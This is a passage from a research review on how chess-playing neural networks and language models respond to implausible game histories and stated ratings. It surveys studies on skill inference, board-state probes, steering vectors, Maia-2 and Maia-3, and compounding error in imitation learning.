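The experimenter also can't avoid this by selecting histories that end in a level position. If Stockfish's evaluations are accurate, no move improves the mover's prospects, so a game that starts level and is level again after a blunder must contain an equally large mistake by the other side. The experimenter would have to judge individual moves and compare them with the model's moves in the same positions after a sensible history.

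### What has been done since

No one appears to have published a repetition of Karvonen's random-opening test in 2025 or 2026, in chess or any other game. No study seems to have inserted blunders for one side at a time and measured how well a predictor plays afterwards. The main behavioural result still comes from two small models that one researcher trained on the same data.

Some newer papers repeat the claim without testing it. *Mixture of Masters* states that weak or implausible moves in the history bias a model towards predicting worse continuations. It relies on Carlini's 2023 post for this, but the post's Bongcloud example involves only a single bad move by the opponent. The paper's own matches against Stockfish begin from the standard starting position.

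Other studies change the history but answer different questions. *ChessArena* (2025) had general language models play with and without a list of the earlier moves, and its measures of performance changed by only 1 to 5%. The moves came from the models' own games, so the list contained no sudden sign of much weaker players, and even an imitator would have had little reason to change its play much.

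In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for legal sequences of moves that would make a chess model continue with an illegal one. They found such sequences for every model they tested, including models trained on random games. The study did not measure how well the models play when their moves are legal.

The closest recent evidence comes from Maia-3, which is designed to imitate human players. Monroe and colleagues found that adding earlier positions improves its predictions mostly in games between low-rated players, and that the improvement shrinks steadily as ratings rise. They think the earlier positions tell the model something about the player, which helps most where play is least consistent. Maia-3 already receives both players' ratings, so the history seems to add information that the ratings lack. But they measured how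 accurately the model predicts human moves in ordinary games, which doesn't show that it would play worse after a history of bad moves.

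## Does it matter how a position was reached?

How a position was reached strongly affects how well at least one game predictor plays. In September 2023, Carlini gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct chess puzzles with either the real game history or an absurd one that led to the same position. The model was about half as successful with the absurd history. Only the history differed, so strange or lopsided positions can't explain the result. Chess-GPT also did badly after random opening moves, but those moves changed the position as well as the history.

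### One position, two histories

In chess, a transposition occurs when a different order of moves leads to the same position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of 1. d4 d5 2. c4 and 1. c4 d5 2. d4. A chess engine encounters many transpositions as it searches, so it keeps a table of the positions it has searched, with the value and best move it found for each. When it reaches one of these positions by another route, it can reuse the stored result.

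A strange sequence of moves can lead to an ordinary position. After 1. Na3 Nh6 2. Nb1 Ng8, all the pieces are back on their starting squares, and the players can go on with any normal opening. Apart from the rule about repeated positions, those four moves don't affect the rest of the game. But a model that imitates players now has to continue a record that serious players rarely produce.

If only the history changes, each position serves as its own control, since it is equally difficult with either history. Tactical puzzles are especially useful because they usually have one move that works against every defence. In other positions, a model that tries to win might set a trap for an opponent whose earlier moves look weak, but in a puzzle it usually has nothing to gain by playing a different move.

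### The puzzle experiment

Lichess offers a database of 3.5 million puzzles taken from real games. Each entry contains a position, the correct moves, a link to the game, and a puzzle rating that roughly reflects how often people find the solution. It doesn't contain the earlier moves, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays well only when it receives the full record. Carlini therefore worked in four steps:

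1. He took about 0.1% of all Lichess games and looked for puzzles that came from them. This gave him several thousand puzzles with their real histories.
2. He gave the model the record up to the start of the puzzle and asked for a move. If the move was correct, his program played the opponent's reply and asked for the next one. A single wrong or illegal move counted as a failure.
3. He used a program called proofgame to construct a second legal game that ended in the same position, and checked that it did.
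4. He compared the model's success with the plausible and the implausible histories.

Step 3 is the hard part. In *EPD to PGN*, Alex asked a chess programming forum for a tool that turns positions into games. Peter Österlund replied that this is difficult in general, but much simpler for positions from short opening lines. He suggested the program "texelutil proofgame", which Carlini probably used. Such a program only has to find a sequence of legal moves that reaches the position, so its games can be very odd. In the example in Carlini's post, one side loses its queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away.

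Carlini describes the model as "only half as good" with the implausible histories. Its accuracy on single moves must have fallen by less than half, because a puzzle requires several correct moves in a row. The sample puzzles in his post require two or three. If a model finds each move of a two-move puzzle with a probability of 0.80, it solves 64% of such puzzles. If the probability per move falls to 0.57, it solves 32%.

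If puzzle solving follows the Elo formula, a fall from 64% to 32% on puzzles of the same rating corresponds to a loss of about 230 rating points. Human players easily differ by that much, so the drop could come from an imitator switching from copying fairly good players to copying weaker ones, but it could also come from errors in how the model tracks the board.

### Weaker players or a lost board

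Carlini offers two explanations. The first is skill inference, where the senseless moves make the record look like a game between low-rated players. The second is that the unusual moves disrupt the model's internal representation of the board. A model that no longer tracks the pieces correctly will miss tactics even if it is trying to win or imitating a strong player.

Either the model lets the history influence its choice of move, or it reads the board less well after strange moves, or both. The design can't separate these explanations, because the absurd games both suggest weak play and differ from the records the model was trained on. The result does count against a model that reads the position correctly and tries to win, since such a model would solve the same puzzles with either history.

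Memory could also account for part of the difference between the two histories. The real games were on a public website, so the model may have seen some of them in training and remembered how they continued. It couldn't have remembered the constructed games. But Carlini had played a few dozen games against the model in positions that he says had never occurred online, and it still played remarkably well, so memory can't be its main source of skill.

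General language models can also be sensitive to the notation of a game record, even though the notation carries no information about the players. *ChessArena* found that models without a list of legal moves did better when they received the game in PGN than in another notation, probably because PGN is closer to their training text. So part of a model's dependence on its input may have nothing to do with inferring the players' skill.

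Counting illegal moves separately would help, because a model that has lost track of the board should make more of them. Carlini's scoring groups them with legal moves that fail to solve the puzzle. A public code repository from October 2023 runs the same kind of test on the same model, using puzzles from Lichess and games built by proofgame. According to Best of AI's summary, *LLMs playing chess are sensitive to how the position came to be* (2023), the repository's author listed logging illegal moves and testing other models as possible next steps.

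### A game that looks like a joke

The model's reply to the Bongcloud (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 Ke7) also suggests that earlier moves influence its play, but low skill probably doesn't explain this reply. A weak player who wanted to win would have little reason to copy the king move, whereas people who know the joke do copy it, including some of the best players in the world. If Carlini's guess about the reason is right, the model was continuing a kind of game in which neither side is serious.

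An imitator can take this into account by letting k in its formula stand for a kind of game, such as a serious game or a joke, as well as a level of skill. The king move makes a joke much more probable, which changes the predicted replies. The header may have helped too, because it named Carlsen, who has played this opening himself, and gave the result as a draw.

This example changes the position as well as the move record, since the king on e2 is part of the position. A tester could separate their effects by playing 1. e3 e6 2. e4 e5 3. Ke2, which reaches the same position without the joke's familiar move sequence. If the model now developed a piece, its earlier reply must have depended on the move record. If it still moved its king, the position alone would be enough to produce the joke reply.

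Forum users reported similar games in 2023. These are single games that people chose to post, and nobody knows how many other attempts failed. In one, a human playing White moved the king from e1 to h3 in the first six moves, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct moved its own king to h6. White checkmated it on move nine. The user's explanation was that the model is at heart a storyteller that predicts what the human intends.

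A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied a pattern in the text without estimating what kind of game it was. Each of Black's first seven moves mirrored the White move just before it, and language models readily continue repetitive patterns.

Other anecdotes are no easier to interpret. A player rated in the 1900s found the model very strong in normal play, perhaps around 2000, but much weaker in a closed game after an unconventional opening, possibly because the positions were unfamiliar. Another user deliberately played terribly against an earlier chat version of GPT-3.5, which still delivered checkmate on move 19.

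### What history adds to the prediction of human moves

With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it is unclear whether the model imitates players. Maia-3 is an imitator by design, so its use of history shows what to expect from one. Monroe and colleagues trained versions with 5 million parameters that differed in how many earlier positions they received, and measured each version's move-matching accuracy:

| Earlier positions in the input | Move-matching accuracy |
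|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

Giving the model seven earlier positions raised its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error is 0.1 points. The test set consisted of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, excluding the first ten moves of each game and moves made in time trouble, so the gain amounts to about 12,000 more correct predictions. It is nearly as large as the 1.7 points that Monroe and colleagues gained by making the model sixteen times bigger.

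An imitator should predict more accurately when given the earlier moves, because it is trained to predict the move a particular person made. Someone who has just moved a knight towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack, even if a quiet move elsewhere is better. Training therefore rewards an imitator for using the history whenever the input includes it, whereas the history is of almost no use to a model trained to find the best move.

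Monroe and colleagues explain why the gain is largest in games between low-rated players by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from the limits of the model, and a better model can reduce it. The other is part of the task itself, because two people with the same rating may play different moves in the same position. Low-rated play is simple but inconsistent, so most of its uncertainty is the second kind, and accuracy seems to level off at around 50% however good the model is. Information about the individual player can still help, and the game's history may supply some.

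It is less clear that the information in the move history concerns skill. Thirty-one positions contain many more of a player's mistakes than seven do, so if the model used them mainly to estimate strength, accuracy should have kept rising beyond seven positions, but it didn't. Plans and unfinished attacks are visible mostly in the last few moves. Maia-3 also receives both players' ratings, so it has less to learn about strength from the history. The result is good evidence that an imitator depends on recent moves, but weaker evidence that it uses them to infer skill.

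In 5% of cases during Maia-3's training, Monroe and colleagues hid a random amount of the move history to prepare the model for positions with few or no earlier moves. This reduced accuracy by less than 0.05 points. An experimenter can therefore give Maia-3 the same position with and without its real history and compare the moves, with little concern that they differ only because the model wasn't trained for missing history.

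Hiding part of a real history doesn't prepare a model for an absurd, made-up one, so Carlini's constructed games might confuse Maia-3, just as they might have confused gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The strange moves would have to come late, because Maia-3 receives only the last seven positions. A queen given away twenty moves earlier would affect its choice only through the position on the board.

### Which models can take the test

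The test doesn't work on the original Maia or Maia-2. Their input doesn't include the game's history, so it is the same for the real game and the absurd one. This is also true of language models trained only on pairs of a position and its best move.

Several imitators receive the earlier moves, including Maia-3 and Allie, which predicts human moves from the full list of moves in the game. Monroe and colleagues list Allie's accuracy as 55.7%, or 55.9% with some search added. Allie would be a good subject for the puzzle experiment because its purpose is known and its input resembles Chess-GPT's.

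Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine that learned by playing against itself, would be a suitable win-seeking model for comparison. Carlini knew of no chess program besides gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct whose play depended on how a position was reached, but Leela's network does take in the last seven positions along with the current one. If Leela solved as many puzzles after absurd histories as after real ones, this would show that a network trained to win can learn to ignore irrelevant moves. If it solved clearly fewer, then a drop like the one in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could occur in a model that had never learned from human games.

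## Is the drop caused by confusion or by assuming weak players?

Assuming weak players probably causes a large part of Chess-GPT's drop after random moves. Karvonen shifted the model's internal activations toward those it has in strong players' games, which restored about half of the lost score. Nobody has shown whether confusion accounts for the other half.

### What each explanation predicts

Distribution shift can confuse a model in two ways. It may lose track of the board, or it may track the board correctly but play badly because it never learned to handle similar positions. Under skill inference, the model could produce a better move but instead predicts a weak one because it assumes the players are weak.

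| Measurement after random moves | Lost board | Unfamiliar position | Skill inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Fewer | Nearly as many | Nearly as many |
| Accuracy of a probe that reads the board | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Making the model predict strong players | Helps little | Helps little | Restores strength |

A high rate of legal moves is therefore evidence that the model hasn't lost track of the board, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of confusion. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* gives an extreme example, using a network that was trained on Stockfish's best moves and receives only the current position, so it has no weak players to imitate. On boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights, the network still made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but only 13.8% of its moves were among Stockfish's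 top ten, compared with 94.2% in ordinary positions.

### Does the model still track the board?

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Chess-GPT has 512 of them after each layer for every character of the game record. Karvonen trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from these numbers whether the square is empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece is on it. On 10,000 new games, the best probes for the larger model classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a network with random weights still classified 74.7% correctly, probably because so many squares are empty. If errors on different squares were independent, the best probes would get the whole board right about 77% of the time.

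A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Karvonen also edited the board represented in the activations. In 5,000 positions, he subtracted the probe's direction for the piece that the model was about to move, without changing the game record. With the edit, 92.0% of the model's next moves were legal on a board missing that piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The board represented in the activations therefore influences the model's choice of move.

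Balogh and Jelasity reached a different conclusion about their own chess models. They chose White's moves to make the board probe as wrong as possible, then looked at the illegal replies this produced. In the model trained on Lichess games to predict the next token, about 81% of those replies were illegal even on the board the probe decoded. The model made these moves even though the probe's information was good enough to rule them out.

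The two results may be compatible, because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his smaller model, editing the best middle layer gave 85.5% legal moves, but editing the last layer gave only 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. A network may use its record of the board in the middle layers and barely use it in the last.

All of Karvonen's board measurements come from ordinary games. Measuring the accuracy of the board probes after random openings would be the most direct test of whether Chess-GPT loses track of the board.

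Balogh and Jelasity provide the closest substitute. They trained a network with 86 million parameters on the same collection of 16 million Lichess games and had it play Black after openings of different lengths. It failed a game if it made an illegal move or wrongly signalled the end of the game. These are the shares of games with a failure:

| Opening | White plays the model's favourite legal move | White plays at random |
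|---|---|---|
| Taken from the training games | 28.7% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 20.3% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 24.4% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 35.1% | 49.5% |

When the model chose for both sides, it failed less often after twenty random moves than after an ordinary opening. This is evidence that the model doesn't lose track of the board after a random opening of the length Karvonen used. It isn't conclusive, because illegal moves could have become more common after random openings while false endings became rarer. Most failures after ordinary openings were false endings, and only 3.0% of games had an illegal move. The second column suggests that confusion builds up if the strange moves continue.

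In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) measured board tracking directly by training networks on 10 million human games to output the exact state of the game after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Their largest networks, about the size of Chess-GPT, got the entire state right after at least 99.95% of moves in human games. In random games cut to the same lengths, they got it right after 96.6% to 99.0% of moves, depending on the type of network.

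Human games can therefore teach a network to track the board through random moves fairly well. But these networks were trained to report the board, whereas Chess-GPT only had to predict the next character. They also did much worse in full-length random games, where the largest network of Chess-GPT's type was completely right only 73% of the time. Those games average about 330 moves, counting each side's moves separately, so they are much longer than an opening of twenty random moves.

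Losing track of the board is a more plausible explanation for general language models. In 2025, *ChessArena* tested how well two reasoning models could reconstruct the board when they played without seeing it. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 5% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking in 1%. The older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely made illegal moves after random openings, so it may track the board better. But outsiders can't read its activations to check, so either explanation could still account for Carlini's puzzle result.

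### The skill probe

Karvonen also trained probes to estimate the strength of the player with the white pieces. He used activations from turns 25 to 35 because it is hard to judge a player's strength from a few opening moves. His first probe predicted a numerical rating and was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Even the random-network probe did fairly well because most of the training games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close.

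He then used a simpler probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, leaving out everyone in between. It classified 90.5% of players correctly with the larger model and 88.6% with the smaller one. With random weights, the figures were 69.3% and 70.2%, so training had added a good deal of information about skill, even though the input contained no ratings.

When Karvonen applied the probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it labelled 99.4% of them as low skill. This result is expected if the model infers skill, but confusion could also produce it. The probe was trained on ordinary human games and had only two labels, high and low skill. If random openings produce unusual activations, the probe might label them low skill even if the model had not estimated the players' strength.

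Random movers really are weak, so the label is correct. A model could contain this information without using it to choose a move. Testing whether the information affects play requires changing it and seeing whether the moves change.

### The skill vector

Karvonen's best method for this doesn't use the probe. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by high-rated players and over 2,000 games by low-rated players, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

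v = mean(high-rated games) − mean(low-rated games)

The result is the *skill vector*, a list of 512 numbers for each layer. While the model played, he changed its activations x in several layers to

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength of the change. A positive α should make the model predict stronger players and a negative α weaker ones. For the larger model, he added the vector in five late layers with α = 0.1. If α is too large, the model writes random characters, so he kept to settings with more than 98% legal moves.

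Each model then played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 in each condition:

| Model and opening | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The share of the loss that each model recovered is its gain from the vector divided by its loss from the random moves:

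Larger model: (43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) = 26.5 / 52.9 ≈ 50%

Smaller model: (31.3 − 15.7) / (49.6 − 15.7) = 15.6 / 33.9 ≈ 46%

The larger model recovered about 230 of the 420 Elo points it had lost, and the smaller one recovered about 155 of 290, slightly more than half in both cases.

The vector is the same in every position, so it can't contain information about which move is good in a particular one. The better moves must come from ability the model already had but wasn't using, much as Maia-2, when given a low rating, predicts weaker moves than it is able to find.

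The pattern of gains also fits skill inference. Adding the vector was worth only about 20 to 35 Elo points from the normal start, far less than after random openings. If it made the models better at chess in general, it should have helped by a similar amount in both cases. An imitator that already predicts fairly strong players in normal games has less to gain there. Karvonen similarly argues that normal games left little room for improvement because the average rating in the training games was 1690, higher than the model's own level.

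After random openings, the vector also restored the larger model's advantage over the smaller one, raising it from one percentage point to twelve. This means the random moves had not removed the larger model's extra ability.

Subtracting the vector is less informative, because almost any disturbance can make a network play worse, and Karvonen doesn't report a control with a random vector of the same size. However, subtraction lowered the larger model's rating by about 490 Elo points from the normal start and only about 200 after random moves. The smaller drop makes sense if the random moves had already shifted the model toward predicting weak players' moves.

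### Is the recovered half all skill inference?

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen calls the result "very strong evidence" that the models predict low-skilled players after random openings. His later paper presents this as only one potential explanation. There are several reasons for caution, though they don't all support the same conclusion.

He reported the best results from a search over layers and values of α, so some of the gain could be luck, but not much. With 5,000 games per setting, picking the luckiest of twenty equally good settings would typically add one or two percentage points, and the larger model gained more than 26. A second vector, built from the skill probe's weights, also raised the larger model's score to 42.2%. The smaller model was more sensitive to the method and reached only 24.7% with that vector.

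The search for settings may have affected the comparison between openings more. For the vectors built from the probe, Karvonen searched for the best positive settings on random openings and the best negative settings on normal ones. If he did the same for the main vectors, the gain from the normal start may be small partly because the positive settings were chosen on random openings.

The vector's meaning is also uncertain. By turn 25, games between strong players differ from games between weak players in more than the quality of the next move. For example, they may have more orderly positions or more pieces left on the board. Adding the vector might therefore make the later layers process a strange game more like an ordinary one, in which case some of the recovery would come from reducing confusion. If the board probes became more accurate when Karvonen added the vector, that would support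 this explanation. If their accuracy stayed the same while the moves improved, skill inference would be more likely.

The calculation also assumes that an unimpaired model would score as well after random openings as from the normal start. If such a model scored only 60% because the positions were lopsided, the larger Chess-GPT would have recovered 61% of its loss rather than 50%. The closest match in the Stockfish control showed no such effect, but this is only weak evidence about Chess-GPT.

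Karvonen says the unrecovered half of the drop could reflect poor generalisation to unfamiliar games or ability that a better intervention would bring out. Adding the same vector at every character is a crude method, and he didn't search exhaustively for the best settings. The effect of skill inference could therefore be larger or smaller than the recovered share.

The larger Chess-GPT was still missing about 190 rating points after Karvonen added the vector. Unfamiliar positions alone could explain a loss that large. In tournaments against the same weak levels of Stockfish, the network from *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* rated about 200 points lower relative to the field in Fischer random chess than in ordinary chess. The similar size of the two losses could be a coincidence, because the networks and positions were different.

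The choice of opponent matters. Against people and programs on Lichess, the same network's ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers think this is because humans also rely on familiar patterns and openings, while Stockfish calculates the same way whatever the starting position. Chess-GPT played only Stockfish, so its results include any disadvantage from facing an opponent that doesn't rely on familiar positions.

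Training a predictor on strong play from random openings would remove the reason to assume weak players, but it would also make the positions familiar. If performance recovered, that alone wouldn't show whether confusion or assuming weak players had caused the drop. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a measured drop.

### Compounding error

A small amount of confusion can grow during a game. In imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, this is called *compounding error*. The system learns only from situations the expert got into, so a mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes.

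Ross and Bagnell analysed the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth at most one point, and the imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations that the expert would reach. The number of points it loses compared with the expert is then at most of the order of

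min{H, εH²}

The square comes from multiplying the chance of a mistake by the number of steps it affects. The imitator has H chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. In the worst case it never recovers and loses every point on the remaining steps, which number H/2 on average. The expected loss is then about εH²/2, or 8 points with 40 steps and an error rate of 1%. If the imitator recovered immediately after each mistake, it would lose only εH, or 0.4 points.

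The 2020 paper also proves that without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid errors that grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for advice during training. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the task's length when actions are continuous, like turning a steering wheel. Chess moves are discrete, so that result doesn't carry over directly.

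A random opening puts a chess predictor in an unfamiliar position before it has made a move. If it can't get back to familiar positions, its errors may compound. Errors probably compound less in chess than in the worst case, because exchanges remove misplaced pieces, and an endgame that began with a random opening can look much like any other.

Skill inference can also make a bad game worse, but in an ideal imitator that samples its moves, it doesn't change the average quality of play over many games. Compounding error lowers that average as the game goes on. Karvonen's results include only final scores, so they can't show which happened.

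### Errors that lead to more errors in language models

General language models also make more mistakes when their input already contains mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this with simple addition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

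The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the earlier errors didn't make the task itself harder. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

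Larger models also became less accurate when the history contained errors. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the input did not cause the drop. If the cause were simply that weaker models get confused, larger models should have been less affected.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to the training objective, since a model trained to predict likely continuations will continue an error-filled record with more errors. They describe this as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". This is close to skill inference, but the experiment doesn't show that the models estimated anyone's ability. Wrong totals might also have made the models less certain about what the task was, which would be a form of confusion.

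The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may have made these models less prone to continue the text in the most likely way. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns from the input also reduced the effect in models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation.

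## Does changing the stated rating change the play?

Changing the stated rating changes the play of models designed to take a rating as input. When Maia-2 receives a different rating for the player to move, its top choice changes in up to 22% of positions. The question is still open for general language models, partly because the best-known comparison used two headers that both had ratings above 2600.

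### How a rating enters Maia-2 and Maia-3

Maia-2 sorts players into eleven rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. For each category it learned an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents players of that level. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) chose categories over a plain number for Maia-2 because people's play doesn't change in proportion to their rating.

The network first turns the board into a set of features, without using the ratings. Two attention blocks then combine these features. In an attention block, each feature has a query, a list of numbers that determines how much weight the other features get when the block updates it. Maia-2 uses the ratings to shift every query:

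Q* = Q + (eₐ ⊕ eₒ)W

Here Q is the original query, eₐ and eₒ are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins the two into one list, and W is a matrix learned in training. The same board features therefore get different weights for a beginner and an expert.

In ordinary game records, the two players nearly always have similar ratings. Tang and colleagues sampled uneven games more often in training, which gave the network more chances to learn each rating's separate effect.

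Maia-3 uses a continuous scale. It learned one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000. For a rating k it blends them:

e = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one, and a player rated 2500 gets half of each. Monroe and colleagues write that Maia-3 attaches both players' vectors to each of the 64 squares at the input, so the rating can influence every layer. In Maia-2, the rating enters only after the network has processed the board.

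The stated rating doesn't determine how strongly a game-predicting model plays. Badanin set Maia-2's rating input to 2000 and matched it against his own model over 200 games. Maia-2 scored 36%, which puts it about 100 Elo points below his model. Since his model rates 1837 against Stockfish, Maia-2 would be at roughly 1740 on that scale. The input stands for a group of Lichess players, and Lichess ratings tend to be higher than other ratings.

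### How often the rating matters

Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 the same positions while changing one player's rating and holding the other fixed. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the model's top choice in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% when they changed the opponent's rating.

Only the opponent's rating could matter to a win-seeker, so the 22% is the clearer sign of imitation.

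Even the largest change in rating left the top choice the same in 78% of positions, probably because many moves, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious to players at every level. An experimenter who tries two ratings in a handful of positions could easily see no difference, even with Maia-2.

As the stated rating rises, Maia-2's predictions mostly shift toward better moves. In about 22% of positions, it predicts an inferior move at low ratings, then switches to the best move at some rating and keeps it at all higher ones. In 27% of positions, the probability of the best move rises with every increase in rating. This happened in only 1% of positions with the original Maia, which used a separate network for each rating band. Separately trained networks differ by chance as well as by rating, so predictions for neighbouring bands often differed for reasons unrelated to rating. Maia-2 uses a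 single network, so only the stated rating changes from one prediction to the next for a given position.

### Does a low rating remove the knowledge?

Jiao and colleagues wanted to know why Maia-2 blunders when its rating input is low. The network might represent less about the board at low ratings, or it might represent just as much but use that information differently.

The researchers took 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at the highest, switching only once as the rating rises. They trained probes to read 172 facts about the board from the network's activations. Most of these facts concern a particular square, such as whether the opponent attacks a piece there more times than its own side defends it. Others cover forks, pins, open files and king safety. They trained each probe on equal numbers of positions with and without the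 fact, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The probes' average accuracy was 96.0% after the first attention block and 95.9% after the second, and it hardly varied with the rating. For a typical fact, the standard deviation across the eleven rating categories was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, so the network stores these facts in nearly the same form at every rating.

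This stability follows partly from the design. Maia-2 computes its board features before it uses the ratings, and it would be surprising if two further blocks erased them. In a language model that reads a game record, the header comes first and could affect how the model processes every later move, so the result may not carry over.

The probes also covered only facts that a program can check on the current board. Tang and colleagues had earlier probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's evaluation of the position, and those probes did better at higher ratings. Probes for simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops, did not improve with rating. So at a low rating, Maia-2's activations probably still encode that a piece is under attack, but contain a poorer estimate of which side is better.

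### Getting the best move back

Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the good moves. Maia-2's final layer converts 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move. They retrained only this layer to give the best move at every rating. They did this separately for each of 71 facts, using positions where the best move dealt with that fact and the low-rating blunder did not.

In a milder intervention, they left all the layers alone and amplified patterns in the activations that tend to occur when the fact is present. The share of new positions in which the model's top choice was the best move rose in both cases:

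| Stated rating | Unchanged | Patterns amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random patterns instead raised the lowest band only to 16.3%, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the gain. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. It can't have memorised a correction for low ratings, so the low-rating activations must already have contained the information needed for the best move.

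The retrained layers did not make Maia-2 a stronger player overall. When Jiao and colleagues tested a layer on positions where a different fact mattered, it did worse on average than the original in every rating band from 1200 up. For example, a layer trained on positions with a threatened knight on f3 may have learned little more than to save that knight. Chess-GPT's skill vector, which was the same in every position, had a broader effect and improved the results of whole games.

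### What the choice of positions does to the result

The selection of positions largely explains the steep rise in the "Unchanged" column, because it fixes accuracy at 0% below 1100 and at 100% from 2000 upwards. The 14.4% for the lowest band presumably comes entirely from the category between 1100 and 1199.

Such positions are a minority, but not rare. Jiao and colleagues started from 2.28 million positions in which Maia-2 switches once to the best move, and about half of them began with a blunder. Tang and colleagues found such switches in about 22% of positions in their own sample. If that rate holds generally, roughly one position in nine would qualify.

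The selection also leaves out the positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating and those where a higher rating makes its choice worse, so the network can solve every remaining position under some rating. The experiment therefore can't show that Maia-2 at 1100 has all the ability it has at 2000. It does show that a known imitator often predicts a blunder even when its activations contain what it needs to find the best move. If a model with unknown aims plays badly under a low rating, its bad moves alone don't show that it lacked the ability to play better.

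### A changed computation behind the same move

The rating can also affect a model without changing its move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. It has eight layers with sixteen attention heads each, a head being one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed, at nineteen ratings from 700 to 2500. He then calculated the average layer in which the work for that move takes place, with each head weighted by its effect:

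average layer = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

He used *forks*, moves that attack two pieces at once, and chose those that attack both king and queen. As the stated rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average layer moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the eighteen rating steps for all four kinds of piece. More than half of the shift for knights came between 700 and 1100. One head in an early layer contributed about the same at every rating, while two heads in later layers became four to eight times as important as the rating rose.

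These figures come from positions where the fork was the model's top choice at every rating. The rating changed which parts of the network produced the move, but someone looking only at the moves would have concluded that the rating made no difference.

Puzzles with mate in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, so work in later layers doesn't seem to mean that Maia-3 calculates further ahead at higher ratings, although Litman points out that expert humans do plan more deeply. Quiet moves and outright blunders also shifted, though less than forks did. The gradual change isn't strong evidence against a sudden switch from weak to strong play, because Maia-3's rating input itself changes gradually, in a straight line. The study is by one author and relies mainly on one size of model.

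### Rating headers for general language models

General language models have no separate rating input, so an experimenter has to state the rating in the text. Acher compared two headers for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in *Debunking the Chessboard*. His usual one described a world championship game between Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, rated 2885 and 2812. The altered one described a tournament game between "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2737 and 2612. Both gave the result as a win for White. These are the model's estimated ratings against Stockfish:

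| | Usual header | Altered header |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves count as losses | 1742 | 1752 |
| Only games without illegal moves | 1789 | 1808 |

The altered header appeared in only 99 games, so a true difference of about 80 rating points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The figures for the usual header match those Acher gives for all games at the same temperature (the setting that controls randomness), so they may include the games with the altered header, though that would barely change the comparison.

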